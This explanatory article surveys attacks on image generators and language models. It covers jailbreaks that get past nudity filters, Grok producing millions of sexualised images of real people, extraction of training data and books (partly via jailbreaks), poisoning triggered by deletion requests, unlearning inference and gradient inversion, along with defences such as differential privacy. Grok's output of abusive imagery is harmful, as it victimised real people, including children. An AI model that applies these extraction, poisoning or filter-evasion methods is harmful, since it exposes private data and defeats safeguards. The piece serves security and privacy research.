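The rates also depend on the attacker's effort. The system's confirmed success rate against DALL·E 3 was 5.2% while it was still searching and rose to 13.3% once it concentrated on what had worked best. A longer search might do better. An ordinary user who never tries to get round the filters will see explicit pictures far less often, though the study doesn't estimate the rate. It also identified no victims. The attacks used text alone, so the results provide little evidence of how easily someone could turn a photograph of a colleague into a nude image.

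The human check also has limits. Annotators often disagreed about whether a picture was explicit. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity and between 0.24 and 0.38 for the other categories. All the annotators belonged to the research team, and White Circle has a commercial interest in showing that image generators need outside security testing, so a replication would be useful. White Circle plans to release its code, which should make replication easier, but to keep the successful prompts private.

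Nudity may be the best-guarded category. With GPT-Image-2, the estimated success rate was 11.2% for self-injury, 19.1% for graphic violence and 31.0% for hateful images, compared with 3.3% for nudity. The three higher figures are rougher, because the team mostly checked samples and adjusted the AI judge's count. *A Safety Report*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave a safe result only 52% of the time on an image-safety benchmark, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 40%. It used different prompts and a different judge, so its results don't contradict White Circle's.

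Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three of the earlier attacks that had high reported success rates against DALL·E 3. When they checked the pictures by eye, none of the attacks had produced a confirmed violation. Some of the earlier successes were harmless pictures that classifiers had wrongly counted as violations, and some of the old prompts have probably stopped working because OpenAI blocked them.

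### Grok and the missing restriction

The largest known wave of AI-made sexual images involved much less ingenuity. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok in plain terms to undress people in photographs that others had posted there, and Grok produced the images.

*OpenAI and Google Take Steps to Avoid Abusive AI Imagery* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. The group estimated that about 23,000 of them showed children. "Sexualised" is broader than the explicit nudity in White Circle's test, so the total includes pictures that White Circle wouldn't have counted. Even so, the harm was much more serious than in that test, because the images showed real people and many appeared in public replies to those people's own posts.

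On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. Two days later, X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and it limited image editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Both investigations concern what X did to protect people, and neither requires proof that a user broke through a safeguard.

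Calling the Grok affair a jailbreak would be misleading, because Grok mostly had no refusals to bypass. Mindgard did find a jailbreak in July, which suggests that adding restrictions changed Grok's problem from missing safeguards to safeguards that could be bypassed.

Some other image-editing models still lacked restrictions in the summer. The European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and seven made a woman in a photograph topless when directly asked to. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* describes a second experiment, in which AI Forensics put up editing tools that recorded requests but produced no images. The tools received more than 1,000 requests in a week, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress somebody, or at least 600 in total. Women were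 the target in 95% of these attempts, and nearly 7% involved children.

These users asked for what they wanted in plain language, so even a simple filter would have stopped many of them. In July, Google published a survey of internet users in the United States, Britain and Australia. Infobae reports that 20% of those who admitted making AI nudes said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. A filter that fails one time in five against White Circle's system might still deter most of the people who gave those reasons.

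### Layered filters and better tests

No single control point is reliable, so large companies use several. Suppose a prompt filter misses 10% of attacks and an output classifier also misses 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get through both. But the mistakes are likely to overlap, because a vague prompt that passes the first check may well produce a borderline picture that passes the second. The real figure would then be between 1% and 10%, and measuring it requires attacking the whole system.

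Layers around the model also offer no protection once someone has downloaded it, because that person can run the weights alone. The safeguards built into an open model's weights are data filtering and concept erasure, and neither is strong. IBTimes UK reports that AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to scan prompts and outputs in the tools it hosts. This would catch people who use those tools in a browser, but not those who run the model on their own computer.

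Developers who use concept erasure should test it with adversarial inputs as well as the concept's name. The models in the NYU Tandon study would have passed a test that used only the artist's name. If the weights will be public, testers should also try to restore the concept by training the model further, as an attacker could. Developers would then learn how much work recovery takes, which is more useful than a claim that the concept is gone.

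Editing photographs of real people calls for tighter limits than making pictures from scratch. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit, so the sensible default is to refuse sexual edits of anyone in an uploaded picture. OpenAI analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together, which matters because each may look harmless alone. But Mindgard told the BBC that it had got ChatGPT to put real people's faces on nude bodies, and that another method still worked after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem.

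OpenAI also marks its images with signed metadata and an invisible watermark. These can help show that a picture is artificial, but that is limited comfort to someone whose colleagues have already seen a fake nude of them.

### The European ban

From 2 December 2026, European Union law will ban AI-made child sexual abuse material and AI-made intimate imagery of identifiable people who haven't consented to it. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to EU rules that entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that breaks the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

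The need for some such rule is hard to dispute. Watson reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, identified 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026 that British law treats as child sexual abuse material, about 40% more than in all of 2025. The foundation wants developers to build safeguards into image generators and test them for such misuse before release.

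A ban is easier to apply to a service that undresses people on request, as Grok did in January, than to a company with several filters that a determined attacker can sometimes get past. In the second case, somebody has to decide how much failure is acceptable and how to measure it. Dmitrii Kharlapenko of White Circle told reporters that tests of image generators have no agreed minimum standard. For GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, a regulator could currently choose between OpenAI's test, in which the safeguards against sexual images held 99% of the time, and White Circle's, in which they held 92%.

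## Recovering training data from image generators and chatbots

Image generators and chatbots sometimes reproduce items from their training data almost exactly. A model has memorised an item if it stores it closely enough for someone to recover it. Reproducing a novel usually leads to a dispute about copyright, while reproducing a medical scan or a phone number is a breach of privacy. Stealing the files that a user has given an assistant is a separate problem and takes different methods.

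### Membership inference, model inversion and extraction

Membership inference asks whether a particular item was in the training set. The answer hardly matters for a picture of a cat, but if a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, it reveals a diagnosis. The simplest version relies on the fact that training lowers a model's error on the items it sees. The attacker computes the error L(x) on an item x and answers "yes" if

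L(x) < τ,

where τ is a threshold. A plain blue sky may have a low error even if the model never saw that picture, so stronger attacks adjust for each item. The attacker trains a set of similar models, some with x and some without, and checks which group's errors the target's error resembles. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried this on small image generators trained on CIFAR-10. It identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. For the best classifiers, the equivalent figure was below 20%.

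Model inversion recovers a typical example of a class. Suppose a company has a face recogniser with one label per employee. An attacker can search for the picture that the recogniser assigns to a particular employee with the highest confidence. The result may look like that employee without matching any photograph in the training set.

Extraction recovers the training item itself. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of word-for-word training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, including some that appeared in only one training document.

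### Copies of photographs from Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues attacked a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, with 890 million parameters and 160 million training pictures. That is between five and six parameters per picture, too few to store them all, so the attacker has to guess which ones the model stored. A picture with many duplicates is a good guess because the model is trained on it repeatedly. The researchers used CLIP to turn every training picture into a vector and looked for groups with very similar vectors, which also catches copies that aren't identical pixel for pixel. They used the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures as prompts and generated 500 images from each, or 175 million in total.

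There were too many images to check by hand, so the researchers needed an automatic test. Stable Diffusion starts from fresh random noise each time, so running one prompt 500 times normally gives 500 different pictures. If many of them are nearly the same, the model is probably reproducing something it has stored. The researchers flagged a prompt when at least 10 of its 500 images were all near-copies of one another. Comparing whole images caused false alarms because unrelated pictures with large grey backgrounds are numerically close, so they cut each image into 16 tiles and judged similarity by the pair of tiles that differed most.

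The last step compared the flagged images with the real training pictures. For two pictures a and b, each a list of d values between 0 and 1, the distance was

√(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d),

and anything up to 0.15 counted as a copy. By this rule, Nasr and colleagues confirmed 94 copies. When they also checked the top 1,000 candidates by eye, the total rose to 109. In 58% of the extracted pictures, the main subject was a recognisable person.

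The attack recovered about one copy for every 3,200 prompts, which is a low yield, especially since the prompts were chosen because they were likely to work. It also requires knowing captions from the training set, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out. But the rule for counting copies was strict. A new but recognisable picture of Barack Obama didn't count, although a private person might well object to such a picture of themselves.

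Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 duplicates in the training data, partly because the researchers searched only among duplicated pictures. They also attacked Imagen, a larger Google model, and recovered 23 of the 1,000 pictures they tried. They then tried the 500 most unusual pictures in Imagen's training set and recovered three, each of which appeared there only once. The same approach recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures for Stable Diffusion. The three Imagen pictures are arguably more worrying for privacy than the 109, since a private photograph is unlikely to have 100 duplicates.

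Some newer image generators build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones as a language model does with words. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) describes the extraction of 698 training pictures from one of these generators, VAR-d30. The researchers' membership inference attack identified 94.57% of training pictures at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 6.38% for diffusion models under comparable attacks. The 71% for CIFAR-10 came from much smaller models, each trained on only 25,000 pictures. The newer generators are faster than diffusion models of similar quality, but they seem to leak far more of their training data.

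### Training text from ChatGPT

The other well-known experiment of 2023 was on text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first tested models whose training data was public. They prompted each model with random snippets of Wikipedia and searched the training data for any run of 50 tokens that also appeared in the output. Roughly 0.1% to 1% of the output was copied. A similar attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave only 0.02%, so alignment training seemed to have largely solved the problem.

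They then found an odd but harmless-looking request that made the chatbot produce very repetitive output. After a while it stopped repeating itself and produced text resembling ordinary web pages, some of it copied directly from its training data. Queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 different passages of training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs the researchers checked for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

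OpenAI had not released the training data, so the researchers checked the output against nine terabytes of public web text. This method misses many matches. When they searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them online, but only 70 were in their collection.

It isn't fully clear why the request worked. Developers join training documents end to end with a marker between them, and a model learns to disregard the text before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspect that long repetition has a similar effect, so the model continues as if it were starting a new document. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the internal vectors for a repeated word did become similar to the vector for the start-of-text marker. But LLaMA didn't then produce training data, so this similarity can't be the full explanation.

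In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the chatbot the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and checked whether it would supply the last 50 tokens. It did so 3.5% of the time, compared with 75% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. Alignment training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. A privacy test that prompted only the chatbot normally would have found almost nothing, which is a good reason to test the model as it was before alignment training.

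On 30 August 2023, the researchers told OpenAI about the attack, and they published 90 days later. They thank OpenAI for working with them to mitigate it, but don't say what OpenAI changed. Blocking the request would stop this attack but leave the memorised text in the model's weights. The attack did not work on any of the other commercial models they tested.

### Books from newer chatbots

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and if that worked, kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that randomly alters the prompt's wording until the model complies. The table shows the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

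| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

These figures count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training had ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it's unclear how much of the rest it had memorised. Harry Potter is an extreme case, and most of the experiments on books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

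Fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's examples, can expose much of the training data that alignment training hides. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of the average test book, in passages of at most 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced over 80% of some books by other authors when given only summaries.

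The Murakami novels can't have taught the models other writers' sentences, and fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Both points suggest that the text was already in the weights and that training on real novels made it accessible again. The researchers could check this more directly with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has published it both with and without alignment training. The unaligned version reproduced a lot of book text, while the aligned version reproduced very little until fine-tuning on Murakami restored most of that ability.

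The size of the effect is less certain, because Liu and colleagues counted any match of five words or more across 100 attempts at each excerpt. In the tests on other authors, 77% of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words and under 6% was in runs of 50 or more. The effect is beyond doubt for some books, though, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, 69% of which GPT-4o reproduced in runs of more than 50 words.

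### How much of the copying is memorisation

A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it if the sentence is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of memorisation therefore needs a comparison with similar text that the model can't have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written after its training ended. Given the start of each passage, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the old passages and about 1.84% of the new ones. Prediction alone could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

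With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and even the 0.04% came from a passage that turned out to be in the training data. Longer matches are rarer, but they are much better evidence that the text came from the training data.

The method of extraction can also mislead. Some researchers search for an artificial prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and count the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues found a short enough prompt for Llama 2 13B to output a famous line from hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but they also found one for a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Luo and colleagues have raised a related worry that hints in the prompt inflate estimates of memorisation.

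In 2025, two groups, led by Liu and by Morris, argued that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete text that was never in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that these studies didn't allow for near-copies of the supposedly unseen text, and that the failure of one method doesn't discredit all the others. Their reply seems right, at least for long passages, because prediction can't plausibly explain how a model reproduces most of a novel, even if it can explain ten tokens of Wikipedia.

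Even strong evidence that a model has memorised a text doesn't mean that an attacker can extract it. Cooper and colleagues measured how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to produce each 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, given the 50 tokens before it. They set the cut-off for memorisation at the probability of the most likely passage in a later novel by the same author, which the model can't have seen. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the cut-off was so low that a passage just above it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

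The 68.5% may matter to a court that wants to know what the weights contain, but the 12.3% is more relevant to someone worried about leaks. Leakage could exceed 12.3%, since that figure is based on one way of prompting. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) reports that an attacker who combined different prompts, model sizes and training stages extracted up to twice as much.

### Removing duplicates and blocking matches

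Since duplicates are much easier to extract, the obvious defence is to remove them before training. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports that removing 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures and retraining the generator reduced the number of recoverable training pictures from 1,280 to 986. The paper predicts a bigger effect on large collections such as Stable Diffusion's, where extraction was more closely tied to duplication.

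Deduplication results are less encouraging for text. The Pythia language models come in versions trained with and without deduplication. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* estimated that deduplication slightly reduced the total text an attacker could extract, but that copied text made up a slightly larger share of the output. The deduplication was too coarse to prevent memorisation. Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of everything, and the three unusual pictures from Imagen show that one copy can be enough for a model to memorise. Deleting a person's data from a trained model is another option, but attackers can abuse that process.

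Output matching checks what a model produces without changing the model itself. The developer keeps an index of the training data and blocks any answer that shares a long enough run of text with it. This should stop most accidental copying. But if the rule blocks runs of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, an answer that changes one word in every 30 gets through with nearly all of the text intact. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that comparing strings can miss leaks that keep the meaning but change the wording.

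Attackers can also weaken filters. While attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ahmed and colleagues encountered Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text and reduced its effect by changing the settings and wording of their requests. A strict filter could even help with membership inference, because an attacker can infer from a blocked answer that the text was probably in the training data. As with image generators, a filter offers no protection once people can download the weights.

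### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

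S might be the set of all trained models that would output Anna's phone number. If ε and δ are tiny, training is almost as likely to produce such a model without Anna's data as with it, so her data can't be the reason the model reveals the number.

Suppose that δ = 0 and that an attacker gives even odds on whether Anna is in the data. The attacker then studies the trained model. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's certainty that she is in the data can rise to at most

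exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)).

At ε = 1 this is 2.718/3.718, or 73%. At ε = 8 it is 2,981/2,982, or 99.97%. An attacker who initially puts the chance that Anna is in the data at 1% can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, but to as much as 96.8% at ε = 8. A developer who advertises differential privacy at ε = 8 therefore guarantees very little, although real attacks usually do much less well than these worst cases.

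The other number, δ, allows for rare failures and needs to be very small. A procedure that published each person's full record with probability 1 in 1,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but it would expose about 1,000 people in a dataset of a million.

Many differentially private training procedures protect a single example, such as one email, rather than all of one person's data. If Anna wrote eight emails in the training set and each has a guarantee of ε = 1 with δ = 0, the guarantee for all eight together is weaker, at ε = 8. Duplicates reduce the protection in the same way, so it makes sense to remove them before training.

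The usual training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which says how to adjust the weights to reduce the error on it, and then averages over a batch. The private version first shortens any gradient gᵢ that is longer than a fixed length C, replacing it with

gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖₂).

It then adds random noise in proportion to C before adjusting the weights. The first step limits how much any one example can influence the model, and the noise hides most of the remaining influence. Both steps also make it harder for the model to learn anything rare, whether a secret or a useful fact.

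### The cost in model quality

In 2023, when Nasr, Hayes and colleagues applied differential privacy to their CIFAR-10 image generators, training failed every time, even with ε at around 50. Language models have since been trained this way more successfully. Google released VaultGemma in 2025, and *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google's tests detected no memorisation in the model, but its developers acknowledge that it is less capable than models trained without the privacy guarantee.

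*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives figures for fine-tuning two models of about a billion parameters. One task was to sort news stories by topic. The other, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 3 |
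|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, news topics | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, MNLI | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| VaultGemma-1B, news topics | 90.7% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| VaultGemma-1B, MNLI | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

Performance on sorting news holds up reasonably well, but on the harder task VaultGemma does little better than guessing. Nearly all of the loss occurs in the move to ε = 8. Tightening the guarantee to ε = 3 loses only another one or two points, and it lowers the maximum certainty that an attacker starting from even odds can reach to about 95%. A developer who has already accepted the loss at ε = 8 may as well tighten the guarantee further. Both models are small, and larger ones might lose less. LLaMA's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because Meta trained the original model without one. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*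 (2026) names another drawback in its title, hallucination, which is when a model presents a false statement as fact.

Most developers will probably not accept losses like these for a general chatbot, though a hospital fine-tuning a model on patient notes might. Either way, developers can measure how much a model memorises by adding canaries, which are made-up items that appear nowhere else, to the training data. After training, they check how much better the model handles the canaries than similar items they left out. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the canaries were pictures of random noise, and some reached the test's maximum score after appearing only twice.

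## Turning data deletion and federated learning against their purpose

Someone who discovers that a model has memorised their medical notes can ask the developer to remove them. Machine unlearning is meant to do this by making the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data. Exact unlearning deletes the record and retrains the model from scratch on the rest. That is slow and expensive for a large model, so most research concerns approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people have their data deleted, and regulators in Britain and the United States have suggested that deletion may extend to models trained on that data.

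Unlearning also gives outsiders a new power, since anyone who contributed data can now change a working model by filing a request.

### Poison that a deletion request releases

In a poisoning attack, someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The damage normally begins as soon as the developer deploys the model, so the attacker has little control over the timing. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Poison*, showed how an attacker could delay the damage, then trigger it with a deletion request.

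They give the example of a social network that trains an image filter on pictures, some of which an attacker can supply. The attacker wants the filter to pass one compromising picture of a politician, but only just before an election. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker uploads two sets of innocent-looking pictures. The poison set teaches the filter to misjudge the target picture, and the camouflage set cancels that lesson.
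2. The network trains the filter on everything, and the filter judges the target picture correctly.
3. Just before the election, the attacker asks the network to delete the camouflage pictures.
4. The network complies and retrains the filter. Only the poison is left, so the filter now passes the target picture.

The cancelling is easiest to see in a simple linear case. Let f(x) be the model's score for a picture x, let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose that training minimises the sum of −y f(x) over all pictures. If the attacker adds a poison picture and then adds it again with the opposite label, the two together contribute

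−y f(x) + y f(x) = 0,

whatever the model's weights are. Deleting the second copy restores the full effect of the first.

A reviewer would easily spot the same picture with two different labels, so for neural networks Di and colleagues used correctly labelled pictures with changes too faint to notice. They chose the changes so that training on these camouflage pictures would push the model in nearly the same direction as training on the target picture with its correct label.

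On CIFAR-10, the poison and the camouflage each made up 0.6% of the training set (300 pictures). When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time on four network designs and about 30% of the time on two others. Overall accuracy hardly changed at any stage, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the attack. On two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the poison worked in 25% to 50% of trials, and the camouflage hid it in at least half of those. But the attacker had to alter about 13% of the training pictures in the ImageNet trials, which few outsiders could do.

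Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a threat, because the attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the model. If one attempt in five succeeds, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Rehearsing helps only if the copy behaves much like the real model.

Their attacker knew the model's design and could compute gradients on a trained version, although the attack also transferred to other designs. *ReVeil* (2025) describes a related attack that plants a backdoor, or hidden trigger, without access to the provider's model. A newer version, in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), was still tested only on CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet, so there is little evidence about larger systems. The provider must also unknowingly help by training on outsiders' data and updating the model when they ask for deletions. A provider that deletes the stored picture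 but doesn't update the model is safe from this attack, though it may be breaking the law.

Research on malicious unlearning of language models has barely started. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which states that no earlier work had studied it, proposes deletion requests that change both a model's written reasoning and its final answer.

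### Checking requests and retraining on shards

The provider could inspect deletion requests for signs of an attack, but the data may look ordinary. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) tested harmful requests made from benign-looking data against several passive poison detectors, and none caught them. Di and colleagues found that their poison and camouflage pictures had similar internal representations in the network, and they expect filters based on such representations to fail. Checks also delay honest requests, and a provider with a legal duty to delete can't easily refuse a request just because it looks odd.

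*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) suggests that users name only what they want a language model to forget, such as a person, and let the provider work out what to remove. An attacker would then no longer choose the examples. But the provider may remove too much or too little, especially if many people share the name. The approach also doesn't obviously suit a user who wants 300 uploaded photographs deleted.

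Exact retraining takes less computation if the provider splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by majority vote. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this in 2021. With 20 equal shards, deleting one record means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. But each model learns from only 5% of the data, which tends to lower accuracy, and every query has to run 20 models. The saving also disappears when there are many deletions. If an attacker's 300 camouflage pictures are spread at random, they will almost certainly reach all 20 shards, and deleting them will mean retraining all 20 models.

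Sharding ensures that a deleted record no longer influences the model, but this guarantee doesn't prevent camouflaged poisoning, which worked in Di and colleagues' main experiments because the victim retrained properly. They expect the attack to succeed against any method that imitates retraining from scratch, but they didn't test sharded models, and a vote among 20 small models may respond to poison differently from one large model.

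Retraining also fails when the developer has found only some of the poison. Schoepf (2024), in *Potion*, reports that removing the known poison and retraining undid only 40.68% of the poisoning, because the model relearned the trigger from the undetected examples. A method that altered the existing model rather than retraining undid 93.72%.

### What a deletion reveals

Carrying out a legitimate deletion request can expose the person who made it. Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient's diagnosis a probability of 92% before a deletion and 71% after it. The prediction would probably change much less for a patient whose record was never in the training data, so the drop suggests that the hospital trained the model on this patient's record and then removed it.

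*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes how the attack works. The attacker queries the model with the record before and after unlearning, combines the two sets of probabilities, and gives the result to another model that decides whether the record was deleted. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) tested the attack on five datasets, and in several cases the attack beat ordinary membership inference. Its advantage was greatest on models that generalise well, because they treat training records much like new ones, which leaves little difference for ordinary membership inference to detect.

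The attack also worked when the provider deleted several records together, so processing deletion requests in batches isn't a complete defence. Hiding the probabilities isn't a complete defence either, because a later version of the attack needs only the model's predicted labels. Differential privacy addresses the cause by limiting how much any one record can change the model.

Having both versions also helps an attacker identify training records that nobody deleted, according to *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025). Other attacks try to recover the deleted data itself. *TRACE* (2026) does this for text that a language model has approximately unlearned.

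The attacker needs access to the model before and after the deletion. With an open model this is easy, since anyone who downloaded the old version still has it. With a hosted model, the attacker must have queried it about the right record before the deletion. A new version of a commercial chatbot also differs from the old one in many other ways, so the effect of one deletion is hard to isolate.

### The privacy onion effect

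Deleting some people's data can also expose others who never asked for deletion. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, trained 200,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured how easily membership inference could identify each picture as training data. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, a tenth of the dataset, and repeated the experiment on the rest.

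At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack had identified 1.5% of the training pictures. If the remaining 45,000 had stayed as safe as before, the figure would have dropped to 0.1%, but it dropped only to 0.6%. The onion metaphor refers to this second layer of exposed pictures under the first.

The most exposed pictures are mostly outliers, such as unusual or mislabelled examples. A photograph of an odd-looking bird stands out less while the dataset contains a few odder ones, and becomes the outlier once they are removed. Carlini and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Removing 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The model might also have used the freed capacity to memorise new pictures, but replacing the most exposed pictures with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from another dataset did not protect the rest.

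Much of the effect on each picture came from a small number of others. For ten pictures that became much more exposed, removing all 5,000 outliers raised the attack's average accuracy from 71% to 90% (guessing would score 50%). Removing 25 well-chosen pictures for each one raised it to 82%. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore try to expose one person by having certain other records deleted.

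That attacker seems the least realistic of those described here. They would need to know which records to delete and be able to get them deleted, and the researchers identified those records using a very large number of trained models. But the same thing can happen without an attacker, because people who learn that their data is exposed are the most likely to request deletion. A provider that relies on privacy tests should therefore repeat them after deletions, which means attacking the model again each time, often with many newly trained models for comparison.

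### How a model update can reveal its input

Federated learning is designed to avoid these problems by never collecting the data. A central server sends the current model to many devices or organisations. Each trains the model on its own data and returns only an update, either a gradient or a set of changed weights. The server averages the updates and starts another round. Several hospitals can train a model together this way without sharing patient records.

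But each update is a calculation on private data, and sometimes the server can run the calculation backwards. This is called gradient inversion. The simplest case is a linear layer that processes one example. It turns an input x into outputs

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ,

where W holds the weights and b the biases. Write L for the error and gᵢ for the rate at which it changes with output zᵢ. Increasing the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises zᵢ by xⱼ times that amount, while increasing the bias bᵢ raises zᵢ by exactly that amount. The two gradients are therefore

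∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢ xⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = gᵢ.

Dividing the first by the second gives xⱼ, as long as gᵢ isn't zero. For example, if the bias gradient is 0.2 and the three weight gradients are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.02, the input was 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The server receives both gradients in the update, so it can recover the input exactly. If this is the network's first layer, the input is the private record itself.

With several examples in a batch, the same division gives a weighted mixture,

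Σₖ gᵢₖ xₖ / Σₖ gᵢₖ,

where k runs over the examples. Two photographs with equal weights would come out as their average. A dishonest server can reduce the mixing by adding a specially designed layer to the network.

Most networks don't start with a plain linear layer, so attackers usually search for the training picture instead. They start with a guess, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until its gradient is close to the one the device sent. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have extended such attacks from single examples to large batches, repeated rounds of training and language models.

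### How well gradient inversion works on modern networks

Early demonstrations used small or simplified networks. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested newer networks against an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but studies every update it receives. They conclude that reconstructing images from these updates appears improbable in modern, well-optimised systems, even when an update comes from a single picture. Three object detectors also resisted the attack under normal training, but one of them, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when devices trained it in the mode meant for using a model after training.

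Most of these researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that sells federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But they gave the attacker some help, including the correct labels, and improved the existing attack before concluding that it failed. Their conclusion does not cover attackers who have a generative model trained on similar pictures, or servers that tamper with the network.

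Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, tested an attacker with a generative model and some control over the network's design. The attacker targeted a vision transformer, which many multimodal models use as an image encoder. The devices fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes most of the weights and trains small additions. LoRA makes inversion harder because the update contains less information, and reconstructed pictures often had their patches in the wrong places. The server therefore specified a network with extra trainable values that record each patch's position, and the gradients of those values helped put the patches back in order.

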